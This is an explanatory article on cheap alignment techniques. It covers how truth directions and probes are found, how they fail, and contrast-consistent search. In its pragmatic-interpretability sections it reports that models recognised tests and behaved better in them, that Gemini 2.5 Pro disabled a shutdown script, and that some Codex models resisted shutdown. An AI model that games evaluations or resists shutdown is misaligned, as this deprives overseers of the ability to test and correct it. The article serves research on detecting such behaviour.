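# Cheap Empirical Alignment Techniques: Truth Directions, Probes and How They Combine

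## What is a cheap alignment technique, and why collect many?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. Cheap alignment techniques are simple methods for this that a small team can build quickly, with little computing power or data, and test on existing models. One such method adds a fixed list of numbers to a model's internal state to change its behaviour. Another asks a model follow-up questions and looks for a pattern in the answers that indicates a lie.

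The best-studied example is the truth probe, a small classifier that estimates whether a sentence is true from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. If truth probes worked reliably, people could check a model's claims without trusting its answers, even on questions they could not answer themselves. Nobody has shown that a probe, or any other cheap alignment technique, can make a powerful AI system safe by itself, so the proposal is to collect many techniques, find out where each one fails, and use them together.

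### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, called a token. A short common word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually split into several. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta used in many probing experiments, has 32 layers and uses lists of 4,096 numbers.

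Each layer uses a token's current list of numbers and the lists of earlier tokens to compute a correction, which it adds to the token's list. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. An activation is the list at one layer for one token. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's activation into probabilities for the next token.

Activations are the intermediate results a model computes. They change with every prompt, unlike parameters, the billions of numbers that are learned during training and then stay fixed. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team that studies models' internals, told Rob Wiblin in a July 2025 interview that researchers can see all of these numbers but don't know what they mean. Researchers can also change a single number, rerun the model and watch what happens, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain.

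One way to interpret activations is to look for directions. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains the idea with an imaginary three-neuron model. Researchers feed it many texts about cats, average the activations, and get [0.8, 0, 0.35]. That list defines a direction in three-dimensional space, perhaps the cat direction. They score a new activation by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. An activation of [0.7, 0.1, 0.3] scores 0.56 + 0 + 0.105 = 0.665, while [0.1, 0.9, 0] scores 0.08, so the first text is more likely to involve cats. A true projection also divides by the length of the direction, which rescales every score equally. Real models have thousands of dimensions, and an activation can score high on many directions at once.

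A linear probe turns such a score into a prediction. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, gives the standard formula:

ŷ = σ(w·r + b)

Here r is the activation at some layer, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a single number that shifts the result, and σ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. Training a probe means adjusting w and b until the outputs match the labels on a set of examples. The language model stays unchanged.

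Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes on image-recognition networks (*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, 2026), and Azaria and Mitchell applied the approach to the truth of statements in 2023. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier by Bürger and colleagues that uses activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B and, after some preprocessing, labels 94% of unambiguous test statements correctly. A high test score doesn't establish that a probe has found truth, though. Levinstein and Herrmann found that earlier probes failed even on negated sentences, which suggests that those probes had picked up features that only correlated with truth in the training data. A probe can also learn to do the labelling task itself instead of revealing what the model represents, a risk that *Not One Belief* (2026) mentions.

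Researchers often grade probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a truth probe gives two true statements scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two false statements scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible true-false pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the probe's AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

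AUROC measures only ranking. The same probe labels two of the four statements correctly with a cut-off of 0.5 and three with a cut-off of 0.3. Anyone using a probe as an alarm still has to choose the cut-off, and a probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when what it is meant to detect is rare.

### Truth, correctness and honesty

Discussions of truth probes often confuse three properties: whether a text is false, whether a model's answer is incorrect, and whether the model is dishonest. Suppose a model processes the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney." That sentence is false no matter who wrote it. If a user asks the model for the capital and it answers "Sydney", the answer is incorrect, but the error alone doesn't show whether the model was dishonest.

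*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty in language models separately from accuracy. It defines lying as stating something one believes to be false while intending the listener to accept it. The test asks a model about the same matter twice, once with a prompt designed to create pressure to deceive and once neutrally, with extra checks that the neutral answer is stable. That stable answer counts as the model's belief. The benchmark measures honesty by comparing the statement under pressure with the belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts. If the question is what the capital of Australia is, a model that answers "Canberra" in neutral conditions and "Sydney" under pressure has lied. One that says "Sydney" both times is honest but wrong. A model whose stable answer is "Sydney" but that says "Canberra" under pressure is dishonest, even though its statement is true.

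The training labels determine which of these properties a probe could measure. Most of the early work labelled whole statements, or questions together with their answers, as true or false. *No Answer Needed* (2025) uses activations from the question alone, before the model starts answering, to predict whether the answer will be correct. A deception probe learns from honest and dishonest responses. These probes should disagree on the cases that matter. If a model sincerely believes the error about Sydney, a truth probe may well score the false sentence as true, and a deception probe that works properly won't flag it.

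Even properties that sound identical can differ. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) looks for a direction that picks the right answer out of several candidates. The standard method, which it tried first, produced a direction that mostly captured whether text was an answer at all. Computing the direction by contrasting right answers with wrong ones separated the two much better.

Truth probes are appealing because a model's output can differ from its internal state. *Not One Belief* notes that earlier work found a model may encode the correct answer while generating a wrong one. Researchers use the term latent knowledge for information that a model holds internally, whether or not its answers express it. The MASK procedure can find latent knowledge only by asking the model, so a model that gave the same false answer under both prompts would pass as honest. A probe might do better in that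 case if it tracks the right property.

### What "cheap" covers

A technique can be cheap in some ways and not others. The correctness direction in *Correctness Is a Direction* is cheap in nearly every way. It needs fifty labelled examples, and it needs no optimisation because it is a difference between averages. Applying it takes one multiplication per entry of the activation. For Llama-3-8B that would be 4,096 multiplications, compared with the billions the model performs to process a single token. The model needs no retraining. Other techniques in this family retrain a model lightly on a small set of examples, which still takes a tiny fraction of the computation used to build the model.

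Low computing needs matter partly because they let more people do the work. In the interview with Wiblin, Nanda said that research on model internals takes unusually little computing power, since it seldom involves training a language model, and that people outside the large companies can do much of it on openly available models. Being testable on current models matters because researchers can find out quickly when an idea is bad. Nanda's team aims to know within two weeks whether a research direction shows promise.

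A technique that takes few resources to run can still be hard to get right. Labels can be wrong, results depend on the choice of layer, and a probe that took an afternoon to train may take months to validate.

### Leong's case for simple methods

Chris Leong made an early argument for taking such methods seriously in a short 2023 essay, *Don't Dismiss Simple Alignment Approaches*. Leong recalled that when he first became interested in alignment, it was common to believe that progress required genius. He thought this belief still led people to overcomplicate things, and in response he listed recent results that had come from simple approaches.

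Two items on the list concerned lying. Contrast-consistent search finds a truth direction without any labels. Pacchiardi and colleagues detected lies by asking a model further questions and feeding the answers to a logistic regression, and the detector also worked on other models. The list also included dictionary learning, which uses a small second network to rewrite activations as combinations of a few recognisable features. Activation steering, another item, saves an activation from a prompt that expresses a concept, then adds it to later runs to push the model towards that concept.

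Leong also cited Othello-GPT, a model trained on moves from the board game Othello. An earlier paper had failed to recover the state of the board with linear probes. Nanda succeeded, largely by having the probe look for "my colour" instead of black and white, which showed that the information had been linear all along. Leong's list also included two examples of a different kind. OpenAI had used one language model to label the neurons of another, and developers had taught models to follow the intended meaning of instructions by training them on human ratings of their answers.

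Leong thought simple techniques work so well because neural networks are close to linear. A network that stores a feature as a direction can write it by adding a vector and recover it with a weighted sum, so training would plausibly settle on that format. Neuron labelling and training on ratings don't depend on this linearity. He thought they work because current models are already very capable and quite steerable. He also noticed that every item was an experimental result. The theoretical problems of alignment have been around long enough that someone would probably have found a simple solution if there were one.

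The explanation doesn't quite fit every technique on the list. The detector built by Pacchiardi and colleagues uses only a model's answers, not its activations, so linear features inside the network can't explain why it works. Simple techniques can also be expensive. Training on human ratings takes many paid raters and an elaborate procedure, as Leong partly conceded. He also acknowledged a larger weakness, that all of these approaches were probably still very far from what the problem needs, and he wrote that easy results might run out soon. He later granted that contrast-consistent search had not lived up to early hopes.

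### The pragmatic turn

Since then the argument has gained support from researchers who had pursued a more ambitious goal. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. In late 2025 it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up that goal to work directly on safety problems. It recommended starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and adding complexity only if these fail.

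The team's leading example came from Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers took the difference in activations between two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted that vector while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. Sparse autoencoders, which grew out of dictionary learning and which the field had spent years developing, did no better than this subtraction.

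Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, concluded from his team's year of work on sparse autoencoders that they do well when researchers don't know what they are looking for and need hypotheses. When the concept is already known and the task is to detect or change it, sparse autoencoders perform worse than steering vectors and linear probes. Truth and deception are known concepts in this sense, which favours steering vectors and probes. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes".

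Sometimes a simpler method than a probe is enough. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an investigation into reports that models resist being shut down. While working through a set of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The researchers read its written reasoning and found a conflict between its instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and they ended the investigation. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clarified prompt, so conflicting instructions don't explain the behaviour in every model.

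*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers now work in this style. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises the approach because using a model's internals is harder, and the resulting methods still have to beat those that ignore internals. A method that does beat them may improve a score without teaching anyone how the model works. That is a real drawback for a research programme, but it matters less to someone who only wants a working lie detector.

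The risk that a test stops measuring what it is meant to measure is harder to dismiss. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that only catches models that write "I should lie now" in their reasoning. It would score very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that mostly endorses the pragmatic approach, argues that this risk deserves far more attention than the post gives it. The Sonnet result may have a similar problem. The subtracted vector might have carried some concept related to misalignment, and subtracting it would then have caused the bad behaviour it seemed to reveal. Nanda's team doesn't believe that happened, but lists it as something to check.

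### Will simple methods keep working?

One commenter on Leong's essay asked whether these techniques would scale to stronger systems and help against a model that deliberately deceives its developers, and thought people should face those questions before putting serious effort into them. Leong replied that some of the techniques might be a trap, in that they would appear to work up to a certain level of capability and then fail after people had come to rely on them.

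Another reader suspected that the field had been lucky because models that learn by predicting text are fairly benign. This reader expected developers to soon use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results, to turn these models into agents that plan and look for shortcuts. Developers have since done so, and Google DeepMind reports that most existing interpretability techniques struggle with large models, long chains of reasoning and agents in complex environments. The evaluation-awareness trick has also given less clear results on a newer model. When Anthropic suppressed the corresponding representations in Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, some kinds of misbehaviour rose modestly, while others, including deception, hardly changed. Astral Codex Ten notes that nobody can tell whether the suppression removed 1% of the model's awareness of being tested or all of it.

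Part of the scaling question can be measured. A commenter on Leong's essay relayed a suggestion to train a linear classifier to predict a feature from a model's activations, and to use the classifier's accuracy as a measure of how linear the feature is. Repeating this on models of increasing size would show whether the linearity that cheap techniques depend on weakens as models grow. It would not show what happens when a model benefits from hiding the feature.

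Leong answered that a simple method is worth having even if it fails later, because it provides a baseline. People can measure their ambitions against it, and its failures show where the difficult parts of the problem lie. The history of probes partly supports this, since researchers needed a working truth probe to discover that negation would break it. But this is a reason to study such methods, not to depend on them, because a method in the trap that Leong described would keep passing its tests and fail only when it mattered.

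That gap is the main reason to collect many techniques. Nanda told Wiblin that he expects no silver bullet from interpretability or any other part of safety research, and that even a moderately reliable way of finding deceptive models would be very valuable within a portfolio of methods. Its value depends on whether the methods' failures are independent. Two detectors that each miss a fifth of all lies will together miss one in twenty-five if their misses are independent, but one in five if they miss the same lies.

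## How is a truth direction found from labelled statements?

The most direct way to find a truth direction is to record a model's activations as it processes statements that people have labelled true or false, then look for a direction whose scores separate the two groups. The computation is easy, and most of the difficulty is in choosing true and false statements that don't differ in any other way a probe could detect.

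### The procedure

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built most of their statements from templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". For each large city, they wrote one true statement and one false one, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China." They sampled the countries for the false statements in proportion to how often each appeared in the true ones. Otherwise, most statements ending in "China" would have been true, because China has so many large cities, and a probe could have scored well by detecting that one word. They also used only simple facts that the models were very likely to have learned, because they wanted to study how models represent truth, not how much models have learned.

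The researcher then runs the model on each statement and saves one activation, usually the one at the final token, which here is the full stop. In these models a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the final token's activation can reflect the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark tested this choice by giving a model a prompt asking whether Chicago is in Canada and replacing its activations, one at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto. The replacements that moved the answer towards "true" were at the city's name, the statement's last word and full stop, and the very end of the prompt. For LLaMA-2-13B, a mid-sized model from Meta, they chose the activation at the full stop in layer 15.

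Using a single token may miss relevant information in longer texts. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* compares three options: using the last token, averaging over many tokens, and learning how much weight to give each token. The best option depended on the behaviour and the data.

The result also depends on the layer, which researchers often choose by measuring how far apart the true and false groups lie compared with the spread inside each group. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports that this ratio peaks at different layers for different tasks, and so fits a separate probe at every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, probes for simple facts about cities almost always ranked unseen true statements above false ones from layer 4 onwards. Probes for sums such as "37 + 15 = 52"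 reached high scores only at much later layers, presumably because the model has to work out the answer before its activations can reflect whether the equation is correct.

Before fitting, researchers usually subtract the average training activation from every activation, so that zero lies between the true and false groups. They then fit the weights and test them on statements not used in the fitting. Marks and Tegmark held back 20% of each dataset for this. The test is essential because a weighted sum with more weights than examples can almost always reproduce any set of labels, including random ones, so a perfect score on the training statements is not evidence that the weights track truth. For example, an activation in the smallest LLaMA-2 model has 4,096 entries, while one of Marks and Tegmark's datasets has only 354 statements.

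### Two ways to fit the direction

Logistic regression uses the probe formula given earlier, ŷ = σ(w·r + b), where r is the activation. It sets y = 1 for a true statement and y = 0 for a false one, and looks for the w and b that give the smallest average value of

loss = −[y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)]

The loss is 0.11 if a probe outputs 0.9 for a true statement and 2.30 if it outputs 0.9 for a false one, so confident mistakes have a large effect on the fit. No formula gives the best weights directly, so a computer improves them step by step. When a direction separates the training data perfectly, larger weights always lower the loss, so researchers commonly add a penalty on large weights. The truth direction is the resulting weight vector w.

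The alternative is to subtract one average from another:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the mean activation of the true statements and μ⁻ that of the false ones. The score of a new statement is θ·r. Marks and Tegmark call this mass-mean probing.

They also use a corrected version, which replaces θ with

w = Σ⁻¹θ

Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much each entry of the activation varies within the groups and how strongly each pair of entries varies together. The statistician Ronald Fisher published this rule, now known as linear discriminant analysis, in 1936.

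A case with two dimensions shows what the correction does. Suppose an activation has only two entries, r₁ and r₂. The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0). Within each group both entries have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The plain rule gives θ = (1, 0) − (−1, 0) = (2, 0), which ignores r₂ completely. For the corrected rule, the covariance matrix and its inverse are

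Σ = [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1] and Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.36) × [1, −0.8; −0.8, 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Multiplying the inverse by (2, 0) gives (2/0.36, −1.6/0.36), or about (5.6, −4.4).

The corrected rule gives r₂ a large weight because r₂ helps estimate the noise in r₁, even though r₂ averages zero in both groups and carries no information about truth on its own. Take a statement with the activation (−0.5, −1.5). Its plain score is −1, so the plain rule labels it false. But r₂ is 1.5 below its average, and with a correlation of 0.8 this implies that r₁ is probably about 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 below the average of its own group. Adding 1.2 to r₁ gives 0.7, which is much closer to the true statements' average of 1 than to the false statements' −1. The corrected rule makes this adjustment, since its score equals 5.6 × (r₁ − 0.8r₂). Here the score is about 3.9, so the rule labels the statement true.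 If both groups follow a normal distribution, the plain rule labels 84% of statements correctly and the corrected rule 95%.

The tilt helps only when the noise in new statements has the same pattern as in the training statements. If the correlation in a new set were −0.8, the corrected rule would fall to 72% while the plain one stayed at 84%. Marks and Tegmark therefore applied the correction only when the test and training statements came from the same dataset, and used the plain difference everywhere else. Inverting Σ can also be a practical problem. With 4,096 entries, Σ has almost 17 million cells, and when there are fewer statements than entries it has no inverse unless the researcher adjusts it first.

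In the example, going from false to true changes r₁ but not r₂. The vector (5.6, −4.4) therefore classifies statements well but poorly describes how truth changes the activation. Marks and Tegmark proved that logistic regression finds a direction with the same tilt, proportional to Σ⁻¹θ, when the groups are normally distributed with equal covariance and the data is unlimited. This is a reason to prefer the plain difference when the aim is to find what the model represents. The plain difference was also usually more effective when they used it to change a model's answers.

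For detection alone, neither method is always better. *Probing and Steering* reports that logistic regression detected deception and high-stakes situations better, while difference in means was better for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. Part of this difference seemed to come from the datasets rather than the methods.

### The first truth classifiers

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, wrote 6,084 true and false statements on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They recorded final-token activations from two 32-layer models, OPT-6.7b and LLaMA2-7b. Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it was not a linear probe and did not yield a single truth direction. The work was influential because they trained the classifier on five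 topics and measured its accuracy on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed by learning facts about, say, cities.

Half the statements were true, so guessing would score 50%. The classifier averaged 71% on OPT-6.7b, using layer 20, and 83% on LLaMA2-7b, using layer 16. These were the best of the five layers that Azaria and Mitchell tried on each model, so the averages slightly overstate the method's accuracy. For LLaMA2-7b, accuracy ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities, and Azaria and Mitchell suspected that the training data contained more about cities. Asking OPT-6.7b directly, with a few solved examples in the prompt, gave only 54%. A classifier of the same design using sentence representations from BERT, an older and smaller language model, did no better, which suggests that the wording of the statements revealed little about whether they were true.

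The classifier was less accurate on sentences that OPT-6.7b had written itself. Its accuracy was between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer, on 245 of these that three people had fact-checked. It labelled about 70% of them true, though fewer than half were. When Azaria and Mitchell used some of the sentences to choose a stricter cut-off than the default of 0.5, accuracy rose to 71%. The default cut-off had therefore caused some of the errors, but finding a better one took labelled sentences from the model.

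Such a classifier might only detect how probable a sentence is. Azaria and Mitchell compared the classifier's scores with sentence probabilities on 14 extra sentences. OPT-6.7b assigned "The Earth is flat" a probability thousands of times higher than "The world is round and rotates", partly because the first sentence is short and familiar. The classifier scored the first sentence 0.03 and the second 0.62. Fourteen hand-picked sentences are only an illustration, but Marks and Tegmark tested more systematically whether such classifiers only detect probability.

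Marks and Tegmark studied the LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Besides the statements about cities, they wrote translations ("The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'"), comparisons of numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, negated versions of some sets, and pairs of city statements joined by "and" or "or". They also added three messier collections from earlier work as harder tests, including Azaria and Mitchell's statements about companies.

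Marks and Tegmark first used principal component analysis to plot the activations along the two directions of greatest variation. This method uses no labels, yet true and false statements separated within most of the template sets for the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models. In the 7-billion model, number comparisons clustered by superficial features such as the presence of the word "eighty". In the 13-billion model, true and false comparisons separated, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. The two directions aligned only in the 70-billion model. Marks and Tegmark interpreted this as a progression with model size from surface features to more abstract ones, with truth among the most abstract.

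In the two larger models, probes trained only on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements about numbers labelled more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly, whichever fitting method Marks and Tegmark used. Knowing the sizes of numbers doesn't help with Spanish vocabulary, so the two tasks must share something in the activations. Difference in means did worse than logistic regression on the smallest model and about equally well on the larger ones. Training on a set of statements together with their opposites improved transfer. Marks and Tegmark explain this with features, such as close association between words, that correlate with truth in some statements and with falsehood in their opposites. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated in both the true statement "Paris is in France" and the false statement "Paris is not in France", so a probe trained on both kinds of statement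 can't rely on the association.

A control set of 10,000 passages that state no particular facts tested whether probes detect only probable text. Each passage ended with either the token that LLaMA-13B ranked most likely or the one it ranked 100th. A probe trained to tell these endings apart learned about likelihood but nothing about truth. It did well on the Spanish translations, where a statement's probability and truth have a correlation of 0.95. In the negated translations the correlation is −0.89, because a model assigns a high probability to the correct translation even after "does not mean", where it makes the statement false. The likelihood probe did worse than guessing on datasets with such a negative correlation. Probes trained on true and false statements transferred better overall, so they must have used something other than likelihood.

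### Why would a model learn a truth direction?

Language models learn to predict text without being told which sentences are true, so it isn't obvious why their activations should separate true sentences from false ones. Azaria and Mitchell suggested that whether a sentence is true helps predict what comes next. For example, a text is likely to follow "The sun orbits the Earth" by calling it a misconception, but more likely to follow "The Earth orbits the sun" by moving on to other planets.

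*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a testable version of this idea, that true statements tend to appear near each other, as do false ones. If so, a model that has just processed a false claim should assign a higher probability to further false claims.

They built an artificial language in which every text has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. Each subject has one correct attribute, as France has Paris for its capital. With probability ρ both attributes in a text are correct, and otherwise a computer picks both at random. A model that ignores the opening pair has to give the correct closing attribute a probability of about ρ every time. A model that checks the opening pair can be certain after a correct one and spread its bets after an incorrect one. When there are very many possible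 attributes, checking lowers the average prediction loss by

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits. That is a full bit if half the texts are true, but only 0.08 bits if 99% are.

Even this small gain was enough for a model to learn the distinction between true and false texts. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the networks behind current language models, on texts of which 99% were true. It memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 training steps and at first predicted them regardless of the preceding text. A linear probe could separate true texts from false ones only after about 7,500 steps. At about the same time, the model stopped predicting the correct attribute after a false opening. The separation never appeared when every training text was true.

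Ravfogel and colleagues worked out the mechanism in a simplified version of the network. The network adds the attribute it has memorised for the subject and subtracts the attribute that actually appears. If the two match, they largely cancel, which leaves a shorter vector. Layer normalisation, a routine step in transformers, then rescales every activation to a standard length. Suppose one entry is 1 in every activation, and activations have length 1.25 for true pairs and 2 for false ones. After rescaling to length 1, that entry is 0.8 for true pairs and 0.5 for false ones, so a linear probe can tell them apart. The researchers proved that no linear probe can do so in this network before the rescaling.

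The evidence from real text and real models is weaker. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, labels record whether the text presents each mentioned event as having happened. Two event mentions from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But an accurate report that a strike did not take place would count as false, so the figure is only weak evidence that false claims cluster. A test of Llama-3-8B is more relevant. The probability it assigned to the correct answer to a simple factual prompt was 4.6 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones.

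In Pythia-6.9B, a model whose developers released snapshots from throughout training, the two phases were much less distinct. A probe for whether the preceding statements were true had an AUROC of 0.59 when the model had memorised 24% of the test facts, 0.76 at 73%, and 0.83 at the end of training, when it had memorised 88%. The separation built up gradually over many layers, and layer normalisation didn't create it. The incentive that Ravfogel and colleagues describe may well apply to large models, but the mechanism they found in the small model probably isn't the main one there.

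*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) offers a related explanation that puts more weight on who is writing. Reliable sources of internet text, such as public health agencies and encyclopaedias, share features like a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model that groups these sources into one "truthful persona" can predict from a few cues whether the next claim will be accurate, even on a topic where its training data contains little from that source.

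Their evidence came partly from Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A linear probe predicted whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful from its activations on the question alone, with an F1 score of about 65%, which is modest but better than guessing. Retraining Alpaca lightly on truthful answers to some of the questions raised its share of truthful answers to unrelated questions from 32% to 58%, as judged by human raters. Retraining on ordinary trivia questions did not help. The new answers couldn't have come from facts in the retraining set, so something general about answering truthfully must have changed. That change may have been fairly shallow, because the correct answer in TruthfulQA is often just "no".

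Joshi and colleagues also trained small models on equations from invented authors, some of whom misused an operator, for example subtracting where they should have added. Probes predicted truthful answers better when the same authors were reliable across all operators than when each was reliable on a different few. This fits their claim that a general truth feature depends on sources that are reliable across subjects.

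The two accounts differ in what a truth probe might detect. If personas explain the direction, a probe could partly respond to whether text sounds like a reliable source, and might misclassify a well-written falsehood as true. The artificial language of Ravfogel and colleagues has no differences in style, so their result shows that a model can form a truth direction without such cues, but not that large models don't use them. In both accounts, the model learns what its training text presents as true, so a mistake that nearly every source repeats would end up on the true side of the direction.

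### What a high score on unseen statements means

A high score on held-out statements shows that a weighted sum of the activations at one layer is enough to sort new statements of the same kind into true and false. The score can't come from memorised labels, and if the test topics are new, it can't come from knowledge of one topic either. On a small test set, the score may partly reflect luck. For example, a fifth of the 354 negated Spanish translations is 71 statements, so an accuracy of 95% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points.

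A probe may have learned a feature that only accompanies truth. Testing on held-out statements can't reveal this, because a random split puts the same accompanying features into both the training and test sets. The probe that Poulis and colleagues fitted at layer 4 was almost perfect on held-out city statements, but among negated ones it almost always scored false statements above true ones. Such a feature can also be built into the dataset. In the deception data that *Probing and Steering* uses, the instructions tell the model to be honest or deceptive, so the probe is restricted to tokens from the reply. Otherwise it could score perfectly by detecting the word "deceptive".

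A high score also doesn't show that the model uses the distinction the probe detects. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of this for ReLU networks, a simple and common type. Two groups of inputs may be perfectly separable at one layer even if a later layer maps them all to the same output, for example by multiplying the difference by zero. The probe would then score 100% on a distinction that has no effect on the network's output. Testing whether the model uses a direction requires changing the activations and observing the output.

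Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that with simple, uncontroversial statements they could not distinguish truth from common belief. Educated people accept every true statement in the data, so a probe for educated opinion would score the same as a probe for truth. Better test sets can't remove this limit, because the two probes would give different answers only on questions that people get wrong, and nobody can label those correctly.

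## Can a truth direction be found without labels?

Logistic regression and difference in means both need correct labels, which people can't supply for questions they can't answer, such as whether a long program written by an AI system contains a hidden flaw. A reliable truth probe would help most with these questions.

Asking the model doesn't solve this problem. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from the research group EleutherAI, points out that people often write false things, so the likeliest continuation of a text isn't always true.

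### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned this difficulty into a research problem. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show if the system takes a proposed sequence of actions. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people, then carries them out. People can judge the video, but the actions are too complicated for them to follow. Some sequence of actions might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond. The predicted video would look perfect, but to predict it correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the fact that the camera would no longer show the real room.

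An obvious remedy is to train a reporter, an extra component that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People could train it on simple cases, where they are sure what happened, and hope it also answers honestly in complicated ones. Researchers call this kind of transfer easy-to-hard generalisation.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every position in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and uses it to answer. The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would conclude. After a successful theft with a faked video, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". In the simple training cases, people are right about what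 happened, so both reporters give the same answers and training on the labels can't favour the translator. If the labels contain any human mistakes, the simulator fits them better.

Many proposed fixes fail for similar reasons. *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues did this work, discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, because the translator distinguishes a real diamond from a faked one and the simulator doesn't. But a reporter could also earn that reward by adding randomness to its answers. The centre evaluates every proposal by having a "builder" suggest a training strategy and a "breaker" look for a conceivable situation in which it fails. One coherent counterexample is enough to reject the strategy, however unlikely it is.

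A truth probe is a simple reporter, and one trained on human labels might be a translator or a simulator. Collin Burns, then a PhD student at Berkeley, took up an easier, experimental version of the problem. He assumed that the model doesn't actively disguise its internal representations, and he wanted a method that works on the networks people actually train, even if it would fail on some imaginable network. He also wanted to avoid human labels. A method that never uses human judgement has no obvious reason to work differently on questions people can answer and questions they can't, so success on the first kind would be some evidence that it works on the second.

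One reader objected that a method relying on properties that real networks happen to have will probably break once developers train a model against it, because the training will lead to cases where those properties don't hold. Burns agreed that his method wouldn't withstand this. He thought the easier problem, where developers don't train against the method, was still a large part of the challenge, and that solving it would help in developing a more robust method.

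### Contrast-consistent search, step by step

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which requires no labels. CCS uses the fact that the answer to a clear yes-no question can't be both "yes" and "no". It searches for a direction whose scores fit this constraint.

The researcher first writes each question twice, once with each answer, to form a contrast pair such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one version is true, but nobody has to record which. The researcher then runs the model on both versions and saves the activation at the last token of each, r_yes and r_no.

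The two versions differ in truth, but they also differ in their last word, and the last word is the more conspicuous difference. To remove it, CCS subtracts the average of all the "yes" activations from every "yes" activation, and does the same separately for "no":

r̃_yes = r_yes − μ_yes and r̃_no = r_no − μ_no

Suppose one entry of the activation is 3 if the text ends in "yes" and −3 if it ends in "no", plus 1 if the text is true and minus 1 if it is false. A question whose correct answer is "yes" gives 4 for the "yes" version and −4 for the "no" version. A question whose correct answer is "no" gives 2 and −2. A probe that used this entry could call every "yes" version true and every "no" version false. Its answers would be consistent but useless, because they wouldn't depend on which answer is correct. If the correct answer is "yes" for half of the questions, the "yes" versions average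 3 and the "no" versions average −3. Subtracting each version's average leaves 1 and −1 for the first question and −1 and 1 for the second, so the entry now depends only on truth.

If the correct answer were always "yes", the averages would be 4 and −4, and subtracting them would remove the truth signal along with the effect of the last word. Burns and colleagues balanced the correct answers in their datasets between "yes" and "no", which they could do because they had the labels. Someone with questions nobody can answer would not have labels.

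Next comes an ordinary linear probe, p = σ(w·r̃ + b), which gives a probability p_yes that the "yes" version is true and p_no that the "no" version is true. A supervised probe would compare these with labels. CCS compares them with each other, using two penalties. The consistency loss is small when the two probabilities add up to 1:

L_consistency = [p_yes − (1 − p_no)]²

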